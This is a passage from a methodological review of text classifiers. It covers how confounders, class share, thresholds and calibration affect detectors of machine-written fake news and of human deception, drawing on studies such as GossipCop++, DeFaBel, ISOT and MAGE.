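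| All except human real | (23) | 94 | 90 | 99 | 53 | −31 |
| All except machine fake | 76 | 80 | 97 | (20) | 37 | −40 |
| All except human fake | 95 | (26) | 80 | 100 | 50 | 44 |
| All four cells | 67 | 84 | 87 | 99 | 68 | −2 |

A detector trained on human-written real news and machine-written fake news was 99% accurate on new articles of those two kinds, but it caught only 12% of human-written fakes and flagged 80% of ChatGPT's real articles as fake. A detector trained on the reverse pairing was instead more likely to flag human-written articles, and it missed 96% of machine-written fakes. The first detector flagged nearly all of ChatGPT's fake articles but 20 percentage points fewer of its real ones, which Su and colleagues take as a sign that it also used features related to truth.

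The empty-cell problem remained when the training data filled three of the four cells. Whichever cell was missing, the detector classified only 19% to 26% of that cell's articles correctly. Without machine-written real news, for example, RoBERTa's accuracies were close to those of a rule that labels every machine-written article fake and judges only human-written articles by their truth. Raising the machine-written share of the fake training articles from 0% to 33% had the same effect, reducing accuracy on machine-written real news from 80% to 22%.

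Detectors trained only on human text worked better on machine text than detectors trained only on machine text did on human text. Averaged over real and fake news, a detector trained on human text was 83% accurate on machine text and 81% accurate on human text, while one trained on machine text was 93% accurate on machine text and 65% accurate on human text. Su and colleagues found a similar pattern in all ten models they tested (BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, ALBERT and DeBERTa, each in two sizes). The models detected between 58% and 85% of machine-written fakes after training on human text, but between 5% and 47% of human-written fakes after training on machine text.

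Su and colleagues suggest that truth may be easier to recognise in machine-written articles. Another possible explanation is how they made the articles. ChatGPT paraphrased existing articles for the real class but generated new ones for the fake class, and the generated ones were shorter on average. Real and fake articles written by people were much closer in length. A detector trained on machine text could therefore learn to separate paraphrases from new articles, or long texts from short ones, and neither would help it find fake news written by people.

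The successful transfer from human to machine text also needs careful interpretation, because a paraphrase keeps the people and events of the original article. If certain celebrities or kinds of story are more common in fake news, and recur in the machine-written articles, a detector could do well in all four cells by recognising these subjects.

### Which mixture to train on

Su and colleagues recommend training a detector only on human-written news if it will classify articles like those in training. More generally, they advise using a lower share of machine-written news in training than in the articles the detector will classify. They want accuracy to be similar across the four cells. RoBERTa's accuracies range from 78% to 85% after training on human-written text, but from 67% to 99% after training on equal parts of all four cells.

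Their complete results support this advice less clearly. Compared with human-only training, the equal mixture gave all ten models a higher average accuracy over the four cells, and eight of them did at least as well in their worst cell. The larger DeBERTa's worst-cell accuracy, for instance, rose from 71% to 76%. RoBERTa, which the paper's main discussion relies on, is one of the two exceptions. A developer who wants similar error rates in all cells might still prefer human text, but one who wants to avoid very poor performance in any cell would usually do better with the mixture.

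Su and colleagues recommend adding machine-written articles to the training data when a detector will be used on news from another domain, because its accuracy then tends to fall less. They tested this on PolitiFact++, a small set of political news. RoBERTa's average accuracy there was 61% after training on human text and 71% after training on the equal mixture. But its accuracy on real articles by people was 31% and 22%, so both versions labeled most of those articles fake. Accuracy fell less after mixed training partly because that detector had already been less accurate on real celebrity news by people.

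The drop in accuracy on real political news depends heavily on the model. After training on human text, accuracy fell by 52 points for the larger RoBERTa but by 5 for the larger ALBERT. In PolitiFact++, real articles written by people are about ten times as long as the fake ones, so the drop could be due to article length as well as the change of subject.

All of these machine-written articles come from the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and Schuster and colleagues used much weaker models, so the accuracies may not hold for newer generators. The division into human and machine authors has also become harder to apply. Su and colleagues already expected that people would often edit machine drafts or have a model improve their own. A journalist's article that a model has polished fits neither category, so a study of current newsrooms would need at least a third level of authorship that includes both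 real and fake articles.

### Sincerity and factual accuracy

Deception researchers need to separate the label from factual accuracy. Liars usually say false things, so a model could appear to detect lies by recognising factual errors. To prevent this, Velutharambath and colleagues define a text as deceptive if its writer argues against their own belief. Under this definition, someone who mistakenly believes that camels store water in their humps is sincere when arguing for that belief.

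They used this definition to build three corpora, together called DeFaBel. The topics come from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often answer wrongly. The researchers surveyed people on 50 candidate topics and kept the 30 that drew the most disagreement. Otherwise some cells would be nearly empty, because few people could argue sincerely for a claim that almost nobody believes.

For the first corpus, of 1,031 German texts, participants argued for an assigned statement and then reported whether they believed it. By this measure, 62% of the texts were deceptive. Asking about belief after the writing risks wrong labels, because people sometimes come to believe what they have just argued. A text that was deceptive when written would then be labeled sincere.

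For the other two corpora, with 968 German and 804 English texts, the researchers established each participant's belief before the writing task. Participants saw five pairs of opposing statements, chose the statement they believed most strongly, confirmed their choice and gave reasons for it. They then wrote one argument for that statement and one for its opposite, in random order. Each person therefore wrote about the same topic in both classes. To raise the stakes, the researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and told participants that their texts would appear in a public forum.

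This procedure splits both sincerity and factual accuracy evenly, but it does not guarantee that they are unrelated. Suppose a share q of participants choose the accurate statement of a pair. Then a share q of the arguments for inaccurate statements are deceptive, compared with 1 − q of those for accurate statements, and alpha is q / (1 − q). If half the participants choose the accurate statement, alpha is 1. If 80% do, alpha is 4, and a model that only recognised common misconceptions would classify 80% of the texts correctly.

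### Cues and classifiers on DeFaBel

Psychologists have proposed many verbal signs of lying, such as simpler sentences and fewer first-person pronouns. Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024), in *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?*, measured how strongly 128 such features correlate with the label in the first German corpus. They applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, since some of the 128 would otherwise pass by chance. No feature passed with the correction, and 13 passed without it, all with absolute correlations below 0.1. Chance alone would produce about six, and because many of the features overlap, a few chance results could easily account for several of the 13.

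The later study by Velutharambath and colleagues also found no significant cues in any of the three corpora, but did find some in four older English corpora. Counting significant cues exaggerates this contrast, because significance depends on corpus size. With 1,031 texts and 128 tests, a correlation must exceed about 0.11 to be significant. In Open Domain, an older corpus of 7,168 short statements, correlations of 0.04 are significant. The strongest correlations in the English DeFaBel corpus are about 0.09, the same as the correlation for negations in Open Domain, which is significant.

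The contrast is real for DecOp, an older corpus of opinions, where the use of "I" has a correlation of 0.30 with sincerity and several other features have correlations above 0.2. The cues that work also vary between the older corpora. A score for authentic-sounding language correlates with sincerity in the two corpora of opinions but correlates weakly with deception in Open Domain.

Velutharambath and colleagues then tested classifiers on held-out topics, so that a model could not succeed by memorizing what people had said about the test topics. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for English and GottBERT, a similar model, for German. They also trained logistic regression on the verbal cues and prompted several language models without fine-tuning them. The table includes one of these prompted models, Mistral-7B. All figures are accuracies on the held-out texts.

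| Corpus | Held-out texts | Larger class | Fine-tuned model | Verbal cues | Mistral-7B, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFaBel, first German | 203 | 57% | 57% | 58% | 45% |
| DeFaBel, second German | 192 | 50% | 55% | 53% | 46% |
| DeFaBel, English | 150 | 50% | 53% | 50% | 51% |
| Opinions from several cultures | 400 | 50% | 62% | 59% | 49% |
| Personal plans (Intention) | 328 | 55% | 70% | 62% | 57% |
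| Statements on any topic (Open Domain) | 1,434 | 51% | 72% | 58% | 71% |
| Opinions (DecOp) | 500 | 50% | 78% | 74% | 62% |

On the first German corpus, the fine-tuned model labelled every held-out text deceptive. In their 2024 study, Velutharambath and colleagues had found that another German model did the same in nine of ten rounds of cross-validation.

The held-out sets are small. With 150 texts, an accuracy of 53% is compatible with a true value between about 45% and 61%, so the English result alone does not rule out a modest ability. In cross-validation on the larger set of remaining texts, the fine-tuned models reached 48% on 654 English texts and 46% on 776 German texts from the second corpus. Values slightly below 50% may result from the paired design. If one of a participant's two texts is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a model that recognises the writer's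 style will tend to give the second text the label of the first, which is always wrong.

Prompted models were told to judge intention rather than accuracy, but they often explained their judgments by appealing to the facts. When Mistral-7B wrongly labelled a sincere writer's text deceptive, the most common reason it gave was that the text misrepresented facts or science. With a simple prompt, the models labelled most DeFaBel texts truthful. Adding examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning changed how often they labelled texts deceptive, but the best F1 scores on DeFaBel stayed between 0.53 and 0.57, apart from one prompt that led a model to label nearly everything deceptive. Larger models, including GPT-4o, did not do substantially better. All of these models are older than the current generation.

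Prompting clearly beat chance on only two of the older corpora, DecOp and Open Domain. On Open Domain, Mistral-7B did almost as well as the fine-tuned model and much better than the verbal cues. Participants wrote true and deceptive statements of fact, so sincerity and factual accuracy largely coincide. A model could probably succeed by identifying factually false statements, which DeFaBel was designed to prevent.

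### Missing signals or weak ones

Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that earlier successes may come mostly from peculiarities of the datasets, and they question whether text alone can reveal deception. Their participants may instead have given unusually weak signs of deception. Someone who argues for a false claim about camels risks nothing and has little reason to feel guilty or afraid. The task also asked for persuasive writing, in which sincere and insincere authors may use the same techniques. The researchers raise both points and do not extend their findings to lies with serious consequences.

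Low stakes cannot be the whole explanation, because participants in the four older studies also had nothing at stake, and models still reached 62% to 78% on their texts. Personal involvement is a more plausible explanation, because the two opinion corpora cover subjects such as abortion and euthanasia, on which people may be uncomfortable arguing against their own views. The 2024 study suggested this as one reason earlier researchers had reached 60% to 70% on one of these corpora.

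But the opinion corpora may have their own confounder, the position a text takes. If most participants favour legalising cannabis, most arguments against it would be deceptive, and a model could detect them by their position. Holding out topics would not fully prevent this, since people who favour legal cannabis may also tend to agree with each other about abortion.

An experiment could separate these explanations by crossing sincerity with position. Researchers would recruit equal numbers of supporters and opponents of legalisation and have everyone argue both sides. If a model still reached 78%, involvement would be the more likely source of the signal. A fall to 50% would suggest that the signal came from position. Until someone runs such a test, DeFaBel is good evidence that short persuasive texts about neutral facts contain little usable sign of deception, but much weaker evidence about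 deception in general.

### Checking a crossed design

A crossed design separates two factors only if the cells differ in nothing else, so it matters how the researchers produced the texts in each cell. In the Grover experiment and the later DeFaBel corpora, one procedure produced the texts on both sides of the comparison, but in GossipCop++ the machine-written real and fake articles came from different procedures. A simple test is to train a classifier on a by-product of the procedure, such as length, separately for each kind of author. Schuster and colleagues did this for true and false answers and got 56%. Running the same test on ChatGPT's articles would indicate how much of the near-perfect detection of its fake news is possible without understanding the content.

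Results should also include the accuracy and the number of texts for every cell. The RoBERTa detector trained on human-written real news and machine-written fake news separates human from machine text very well, but its average accuracy over the four cells is 57%. From that average alone, a reader could conclude that the detector has learned almost nothing.

Reporting results by cell requires larger test sets. Each fake-news cell in the GossipCop++ test has about 817 articles, which keeps the standard error below 2 points. The smallest cells in PolitiFact++ have 97 articles and a standard error of up to 5 points. Dividing the 150 held-out English DeFaBel texts by sincerity and factual accuracy would leave an average of about 38 per cell and a standard error of about 8 points, which is too large to distinguish a weak signal from none.

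## Separating lost discrimination from a misplaced threshold

A detector's F1 can fall even when it still ranks the texts in almost the right order. Its scores may have shifted relative to the threshold, or positive texts may have become rarer, which lowers precision and F1 even if the detector's true and false positive rates stay the same. Choosing a new threshold can recover much of the F1 lost in these ways, but it cannot correct a poor ranking.

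In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026) tested three detectors on short news articles, three quarters of which were machine-written. They trained one detector on a varied collection of web text and two on HC3 Plus, an extended version of HC3. All three used a threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
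| RoBERTa, varied web text | 48% | 0.08% | 61% | 0.995 |
| RoBERTa, HC3 Plus | 99.7% | 43% | 89% | 0.806 |
| DistilBERT, HC3 Plus | 46% | 0.08% | 59% | 0.896 |

The RoBERTa trained on web text misses half of the machine-written articles, but only because its threshold is too high. Its ROC-AUC is 0.995, so some threshold must catch 90% of them at a false-positive rate of 5% or less. The RoBERTa trained on HC3 Plus has by far the best accuracy and the worst ranking. Its accuracy is high because it flags 86% of the articles, and 75% are machine-written. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, has both poor ranking and a misplaced threshold to some degree.

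### Precision depends on the class share

Let π be the class share, R the recall and F the false-positive rate (the share of genuine texts that the detector flags). Correctly flagged texts then make up πR of the test set, and wrongly flagged ones (1 − π)F. Precision P is therefore:

P = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, writes this with r = π / (1 − π), the number of positive texts per genuine text, and derives F1 from it:

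P = R / (R + F/r)

F1 = 2R / (R + 1 + F/r)

The class share enters only through F/r, which grows as positive texts become rarer.

Solving the precision formula for F gives

F = rR(1 − P) / P

Readers can therefore recover the false-positive rate from any paper that reports precision, recall and the class share.

### Four scores for one fall

Verma's audit of fake-news classifiers divides a fall into parts by comparing several scores. With one substitution, explained below, the procedure is:

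1. Calculate F1 at the deployed threshold. This is the performance users would get.
2. Calculate F1 at the threshold that maximises it on the test set. The gain over the first score is the cost of the misplaced threshold at the new class share.
3. Calculate ROC-AUC and compare it with its value on familiar data.
4. Restore the original class share by resampling, and calculate F1 at the deployed threshold again. Verma keeps every fake article, draws as many real ones as the original share requires, and averages 20 such draws. The formula for F1 gives nearly the same answer without any resampling.

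Performance at the best threshold is an upper limit, since finding that threshold requires the test labels. Which threshold is best also depends on the measure used. In a simulation from *Performance metrics in machine learning* by Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. Of the five thresholds they compare, the one chosen to maximise F1 had the highest cost, 473.5 per 1,000 cases, while one chosen to minimise cost had a cost of 279.5.

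Threshold choice can also distort comparisons between methods. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a method that seemed to improve F1 by 0.089 on diabetes data with a changed class share. The improvement disappeared when the baseline's threshold was also chosen on the original data.

### The ISOT corpus before any shift

Verma audited the ISOT corpus, which contains 21,417 real articles from Reuters and 23,481 fake ones. Verma first used logistic regression on words and word pairs to look for easy ways to predict the label within the corpus.

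| Input or change | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only, without the article | 1.000 |
| Headline and article, no precautions | 0.994 |
| After removing duplicates | 0.987 |
| After removing the agency's name | 0.989 |
| After removing both | 0.981 |
| Both removed, headline only | 0.927 |
| Both removed, 543 training articles instead of 27,177 | 0.933 |
| Both removed, 1,000 most heavily weighted words deleted | 0.926 |

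Each article comes with a subject field, such as "worldnews". Real articles have one of two subjects and fake articles have one of six others, so the field alone determines whether an article is real or fake. Classifiers that read only the text never see this field, but resampling still cannot break the link between subject and label, because no subject in the corpus has both real and fake articles.

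The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. In an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set, so a classifier could label those articles from memory. But removing both the duplicates and the agency's name lowered F1 by only 1.2 points, so neither explains the high scores.

The remaining signal is easy to learn and spread over many words. The classifier reached 95% of its final F1 with 2% of the training articles. Deleting the 100 most heavily weighted words reduced F1 to 0.960, and deleting 1,000 reduced it to 0.926. A vocabulary of 5,000 terms did as well as an unrestricted one of 175,406.

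Verma argues that a task that requires real inference would not become this easy after a few hundred examples. That is plausible for fact-checking, but a quick rise in F1 shows only that some signal is easy to learn, and that signal could be legitimate. The words that indicate each class are better evidence for Verma's argument. Those for real news include "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports. Those for fake news include "video", "featured" and "getty", which come from web pages and picture credits. Verma also checked the procedure by shuffling the labels at random, and ROC-AUC dropped to 0.497, as expected.

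### New topics

In Verma's main test, the real articles were about US politics in training and world news in testing, and the fake articles came from three subjects in training and three different ones in testing. This changed the share of fake articles from 0.461 to 0.119. In another test, Verma trained on older articles and tested on newer ones, which changed the share to 0.113.

The table compares a fine-tuned DistilBERT with the best of four linear models, which give each word or word pair a fixed weight. The false-positive rates follow from the formula above or from Verma's counts.

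| Model and test | F1, deployed threshold | F1, best threshold | F1, original share | ROC-AUC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, random split | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.9995 | 0.6% |
| Linear, new topics | 0.807 | 0.889 | 0.943 | 0.9872 | 5.5% |
| Linear, later dates | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.9993 | 0.4% |
| DistilBERT, random split | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.0000 | 0.02% |
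| DistilBERT, new topics | 0.259 | 0.802 | 0.689 | 0.9654 | 77% |
| DistilBERT, later dates | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 1.0000 | 0.2% |

On new topics, DistilBERT's F1 falls from 0.999 to 0.259, but a random fake article still scores above a random real one 96.5% of the time. DistilBERT's recall is 0.9992 and its precision is 0.1489. The ratio of fake to real articles is 0.119 / 0.881 = 0.135, so the false-positive rate is 0.135 × 0.9992 × 0.8511 / 0.1489, or about 0.77. This means DistilBERT flags roughly 7,500 of the 9,700 real articles as fake.

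At the original share of 0.461, r is 0.855, and the same error rates give an F1 of 2 × 0.9992 / (1.9992 + 0.77 / 0.855) = 0.69, which matches Verma's resampled value. This score is poor, because labelling every article fake would give 0.63.

Even so, 0.69 understates how well DistilBERT ranks the articles, because it is based on the threshold of 0.5. At the new share, the best threshold gives an F1 of 0.80. The same threshold would give at least as high an F1 at the original share, where F/r is smaller. Verma treats the resampled F1 as a fair comparison of discriminative power, but resampling removes only the effect of the class share. To remove the effect of the threshold as well, researchers would have to search for the best threshold on the resampled articles.

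How much of a fall in F1 is attributed to the class share depends on whether the class share or the error rates are changed first. The next table gives F1 for each combination of error rates and class share.

| Error rates | Share 0.461 | Share 0.119 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, as in the random split | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| Linear, as on new topics | 0.943 | 0.807 |
| DistilBERT, as in the random split | 0.999 | 0.999 |
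| DistilBERT, as on new topics | 0.689 | 0.259 |

Verma attributes most of the linear model's 18-point fall in F1 to the class share and the threshold, since restoring the share brings F1 back to 0.943. But the effect of the share depends on the error rates. The change in share alone would have lowered the linear model's F1 by only 1.7 points, and the same change lowers it by 13.6 points once the false-positive rate has risen to 5.5%. For DistilBERT, it lowers F1 by less than 0.1 points at the old error rates and by 43 points at the new ones. Reporting recall and the false-positive rate before and after the shift avoids having to divide up this joint effect.

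### Why average precision is the wrong comparison

Verma measures ranking by average precision rather than ROC-AUC. For the linear model, it falls from 0.9995 in the random split to 0.9475 on new topics. Average precision is unaffected by changes in the threshold, but it does depend on the class share. The formula for precision applies at every threshold, so a smaller class share lowers the entire precision-recall curve. Verma, however, describes average precision as unaffected by both changes and therefore attributes the whole 5.2-point drop to lost discrimination.

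In a simulation, Baygin and colleagues isolated the effect of making positives rare. They took 100 positive and 100 negative scores, then repeated each negative score 99 times. ROC-AUC stayed at 0.866, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

In ISOT, changing the share from 0.461 to 0.119 multiplies F/r by 6.3. When precision is close to 1, its distance from 1 grows by about the same factor. If a linear model ranked articles as well as before, its average precision would therefore fall from 0.9995 to about 0.997. In the test on later dates, average precision was 0.9964, close to this estimate, and ROC-AUC barely changed.

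So the class share alone explains about 0.3 of the 5.2 points. The rest involves worse ranking, but the rarity of fake articles magnifies the loss. Converting 0.9475 to the original share with the precision formula gives 0.991. This is an upper limit because precision varies along the curve, so the loss at equal shares could be as small as 0.8 points.

ROC-AUC gives a cleaner comparison. On new topics, the linear model ranks 1.3% of pairs of real and fake articles in the wrong order, up from 0.05%, and DistilBERT ranks 3.5% in the wrong order, up from almost zero. Both models lose some ability to discriminate, DistilBERT more than the linear model, but their ROC-AUCs differ far less than their F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.26.

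Average precision is still useful for comparing models on one test set, because the class share is the same for all of them. Verma prefers it to ROC-AUC because fake articles are rare in the shifted tests, a common reason for that choice. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes that class imbalance makes average precision the better measure in general, and argues that its dependence on the class share is more useful in some contexts than in others. An editor who wants to know how many alerts will be false needs a measure that reflects the actual share. To compare test sets with different shares, researchers can calculate precision-based scores at one fixed reference share, as in *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019).

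### When ROC-AUC falls but ranking within groups does not

The share of each class does not affect ROC-AUC only if the mix of texts within each class stays the same. A confounding shift changes the mix of topics within each class, so it can lower ROC-AUC even if the classifier gives every text the same score as before.

Suppose the detector from the earlier two-cue example always recognises the topic and correctly identifies human or machine authorship from the writing style 70% of the time. Its ROC-AUC is 0.86 on the training data but 0.26 on the reversed data, where most human texts are medical and score higher than most machine-written texts, which are financial. Within each topic, however, ROC-AUC is 0.70 on both datasets. Using a separate threshold for each topic would give 70% accuracy on either dataset.

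A low overall ROC-AUC can therefore result from a threshold that is misplaced differently in each group. Researchers who have recorded the confounder should calculate ROC-AUC within each of its values as well as overall. They cannot do this for subject in ISOT, because each subject contains only one class.

These scores locate a fall without identifying which change in the texts caused it. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a fall among three causes:

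- more examples of kinds that are familiar from training but difficult
- a changed relation between the input and the label
- examples of kinds that were rare or absent in training.

One method is to train an additional classifier to distinguish old examples from new ones, then give most weight to the examples it cannot confidently assign to either set. Among these examples, a difference in performance between the old and new sets reflects a change in the relation between input and label. The method needs labels for some new examples and enough overlap between the two sets. World news and US politics articles may have too little in common for it to work well on ISOT.

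### Validation scores as a warning

Developers usually choose a model by its score on a validation set, which they hold back from training. Verma took the validation articles from the same topics as the training articles, since a developer would rarely have labelled articles on topics that have yet to appear.

| Validation F1 before the test on | Linear | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.9924 | 0.9992 |
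| New topics | 0.9928 | 0.9995 |
| Later dates | 0.9684 | 0.9956 |

Both models had their highest validation score before the test on which their performance fell most, and their lowest before the test on later dates, where it barely fell. Choosing a model by validation score would also have meant picking DistilBERT over the linear model for use on new topics, even though DistilBERT's F1 at the deployed threshold was 55 points lower there.

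The result held across five random seeds. DistilBERT's F1 averaged 0.9999 on validation data and 0.258 on new topics, where its standard deviation was 0.024. ROC-AUC varied more, with a mean of 0.946 and a standard deviation of 0.033. In all five runs, DistilBERT's average precision on new topics was lower than the linear model's. This comparison is fair because both models were tested on the same articles.

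Testing on later articles is a common way to make an evaluation more realistic, but it did not reveal the problem here either. According to Verma, the publishers' house styles hardly changed over the period, so whatever distinguished the publishers in the older articles still did so in the newer ones. The linear model's F1 fell from 0.990 to 0.977 because a smaller share of the newer articles was fake, while its error rates were no worse than before.

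The detector that Shen and colleagues tested on held-out domains gave nearly all texts extreme scores, whether it classified them correctly or not. Extreme scores are therefore no evidence that the texts resemble the training data.

### From ISOT to LIAR

Verma also trained the models on all of ISOT and tested them on 1,267 political statements from LIAR, 43.6% of which count as fake.

| Model | ROC-AUC on LIAR |
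|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.540 |
| Best linear model on ISOT | 0.562 |
| DistilBERT | 0.569 |

A better threshold would help little here, because the models' rankings are close to random. None of the models was as accurate as a rule that labels every statement real, which is right 56.4% of the time. For a test set this size, the standard error of a chance-level ROC-AUC is about 0.016. All three models therefore rank statements slightly better than chance, but much too weakly to be useful.

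Missing vocabulary is not a sufficient explanation, since every LIAR statement contains at least one term from the ISOT vocabulary. The datasets also differ in more than their source, because ISOT labels whole articles and LIAR labels single claims, which are far shorter and contain less of any signal. Verma acknowledges this and proposes a test on another corpus of full articles.

The audit also includes no score for a classifier trained on LIAR itself, so much of the failure may come from how hard it is to judge a short claim without outside evidence. The result shows that what the models learned from ISOT is almost useless on LIAR, but it doesn't show how well they would classify articles from new publishers.

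### What resetting the threshold requires

The easiest case is a change in the class share alone. Williams notes that if a score is a correct probability, its log-odds are the sum of the evidence in the text and ln r. Changing the share from 0.461 to 0.119 lowers the log-odds of every text by ln 6.3, or about 1.85, so the threshold that minimises errors moves from 0.5 to 0.86 on the old scores. A developer needs to know only the new share to make this correction.

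The correction assumes that the texts in each class are the same as before, so the false-positive rate at the old threshold should not change. On ISOT's new topics, DistilBERT's false-positive rate rose from 0.02% to 77%, so the real articles' scores must have shifted for another reason. The size of that shift cannot be measured on data from the training distribution. Morloher and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on in-distribution validation data, but DistilBERT's validation F1 was already 0.9995 at the default threshold, which left almost no room for improvement.

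Texts from the new distribution are therefore necessary. *MAGE* (2023), which introduced the benchmark of that name, shows how few can be enough. Its best detector was Longformer, a language model that accepts long texts. On unseen domains, it recognised 98.8% of the machine-written texts but only 38.1% of the human ones, although its ROC-AUC was 0.93. The researchers then adjusted the threshold for each of the ten held-out domains using 0.1% of its data, which for one domain meant four texts, and applied the average threshold to all ten.

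| Test | Average recall before | Average recall after | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen domains | 68.4% | 81.8% | 0.93 |
| Unseen domains, text by GPT-4 | 75.8% | 86.5% | 0.94 |
| The same texts, paraphrased | 66.9% | 62.9% | 0.75 |

Average recall is the mean of recall on human-written and machine-written texts. Adjusting the threshold raised it where the classifier still ranked texts well. On paraphrased texts, where ROC-AUC was 0.75, the adjustment lowered average recall because recall on machine-written texts fell from 81.7% to 37.1%.

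A handful of texts can correct a badly misplaced threshold but cannot guarantee a low false-positive rate. Even if a detector flags none of 300 human texts, its true false-positive rate could be about 1% at the 95% confidence level. Human texts alone are enough for this purpose, as with the Kazakh detector described earlier, but machine-written texts are also needed to measure how many of them the new threshold misses. The sample must also resemble the texts the detector will be used on next, so another change of topic would require a new sample.

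### Good calibration does not rule out a shortcut

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that 80% of the texts with a score of 0.8 are positive. Calibration can worsen without any change in ranking, which ROC-AUC measures. When Baygin and colleagues halved or doubled the log-odds of a set of calibrated scores, ROC-AUC remained 0.825, but the expected calibration error rose from 0.013 to 0.106 and 0.094, respectively. This error is the average difference between the mean score and the actual frequency in groups of predictions with similar scores, weighted by group size.

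Calibration on familiar data doesn't show why a classifier's scores are right. The detector in the original two-cue example is perfectly calibrated in training because its scores are the true probabilities given both cues. When style and topic both indicate a machine, it gives a score of 0.89, and 89% of such texts are machine-written. After the association between topic and label reverses, only 41% are. When topic indicates a machine but style indicates a human, the score is 0.59, and the actual share falls from 59% to 11%. The detector becomes miscalibrated because it still uses topic in the way that was correct in training.

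In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz looked for this problem in five fine-tuned language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight text-classification tasks. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if the three words that influenced it most were among those most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. They report that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on such words. In judging whether sentences are grammatical, for instance, BERT had the lowest calibration error (0.11) and the highest share of shortcut predictions (67%), while DeBERTa had 0.22 and 54%.

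The pattern does not hold for every task. In question classification, BERT again relied most on shortcuts, at 97%, but had by far the highest calibration error, 0.39. The definition of a shortcut is also broad enough to include legitimate evidence of sentiment, such as "awesome" in a positive review. These results are therefore weak evidence that better calibration generally goes with more shortcuts, but they do show that a well-calibrated model can rely heavily on them. In sorting news by topic, all five models had a calibration error of 0.01, while between 92% and 97% of their predictions relied on words strongly associated with the label.

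## What a fall in performance shows about the property learned

If a classifier's ROC-AUC has fallen even within each value of the confounder, the classifier separates the two classes less well in the new data, and a misplaced threshold cannot be the whole explanation. At least five different problems can cause such a fall, so the fall alone does not show that the classifier never learned the intended property.

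| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier relies on the confounder | Errors gather in the cells where the confounder misleads, and accuracy can fall below chance if the association reverses | Compare accuracy across cells, or edit texts to change only the confounder |
| The label means something else in the second corpus | Errors gather where the two labelling rules disagree | Relabel a sample by the first corpus's rule |
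| The new texts are unfamiliar | Errors spread across the cells and are rarer in texts that resemble the training data | Compare accuracy on more and less familiar texts |
| The new texts contain no usable signal | Classifiers perform at chance even after training on balanced data from the second corpus | Train and test within the second corpus |
| The model represents the property but gives other features more weight | A new last layer restores accuracy | Refit the last layer on balanced data |

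Several of these explanations can be true at once. A detector that relies on topic may also represent authorship internally, and texts from a new corpus are nearly always unfamiliar to it in some way.

### Where the errors fall

Suppose a detector trained on the medicine and finance texts is 60% accurate on a second corpus, which has the same number of texts for each combination of topic and author type (human or machine). If it correctly classifies 95% of the typical texts (machine-written medicine and human-written finance) and 25% of the untypical ones, topic explains most of its errors. If it correctly classifies 60% of both, topic does not explain the errors, and unfamiliar texts or a weak signal are more likely causes.

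Even the detector with accuracies of 95% and 25% has learned something besides topic. If it used only topic, and recognised topics equally well in every cell, the two accuracies would add up to 100%, and its accuracy over four cells of equal size would be 50%. Its actual accuracy is 60%, so it must also use information about either authorship or an unrecorded confounder.

Accuracy below chance is a stronger clue, because weak or missing evidence moves accuracy towards 50% and only misleading evidence can push it lower. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports below-chance accuracy for ordinary training when a very strong spurious correlation was reversed in the test data. Such a score shows that some cue has reversed, but not necessarily the one the researchers suspected.

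The lengths of misclassified texts can also help to separate a length confounder from a lack of evidence in short texts. A detector that uses brevity as a sign of machine authorship should wrongly flag short human texts and miss long machine-written ones. If short texts contain too little evidence, both kinds of error should involve short texts. The detector's errors in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) fit a lack of evidence better. The machine-written texts it missed averaged 177 words, compared with 243 for those it caught, and the human texts it wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for the rest. The gap is larger for human texts, so the detector may also have relied partly on brevity.

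### Edited pairs

Comparing cells requires a record of the confounder, and other factors may differ between them. Researchers can avoid both problems by editing a text and comparing the classifier's scores before and after. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a contrastive evaluation. They distinguish it from stratified evaluations, which compare groups within one test set, and shifted evaluations, which use a different test distribution.

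A classifier's score should change when an edit to the text alters only the intended property, and stay the same when an edit alters only the confounder. If the score changes in both cases, the classifier has partly learned the property but also uses the confounder.

*UNMASK* (2026) applies edits of the first kind to MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs whose sentences share more than two words are more likely to have the label "follows". Removing this overlap lowered the probability that BERT and RoBERTa assigned to that label by an average of 15 percentage points. The researchers examined ten suspicious features, of which six affected both models and three affected only BERT. A feature's correlation with the label therefore does not show that a particular model uses it.

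Such edits rarely change only one factor. Removing shared words, for example, can also remove real evidence that one sentence follows from the other. A useful control is to remove the same number of unshared words and check whether the score drops as much.

For authorship detection, *Trace Is In Sentences* (2025) describes two edits that could serve this purpose, although it uses them in training. One replaces 30% of the verbs and nouns with synonyms, and the other generates text on a new topic while keeping the relations between sentences. Changing only the author is harder, because another author would also choose different words. Changing only whether a statement is true can be as simple as replacing one country's name with another.

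### A different label, unfamiliar texts or no signal

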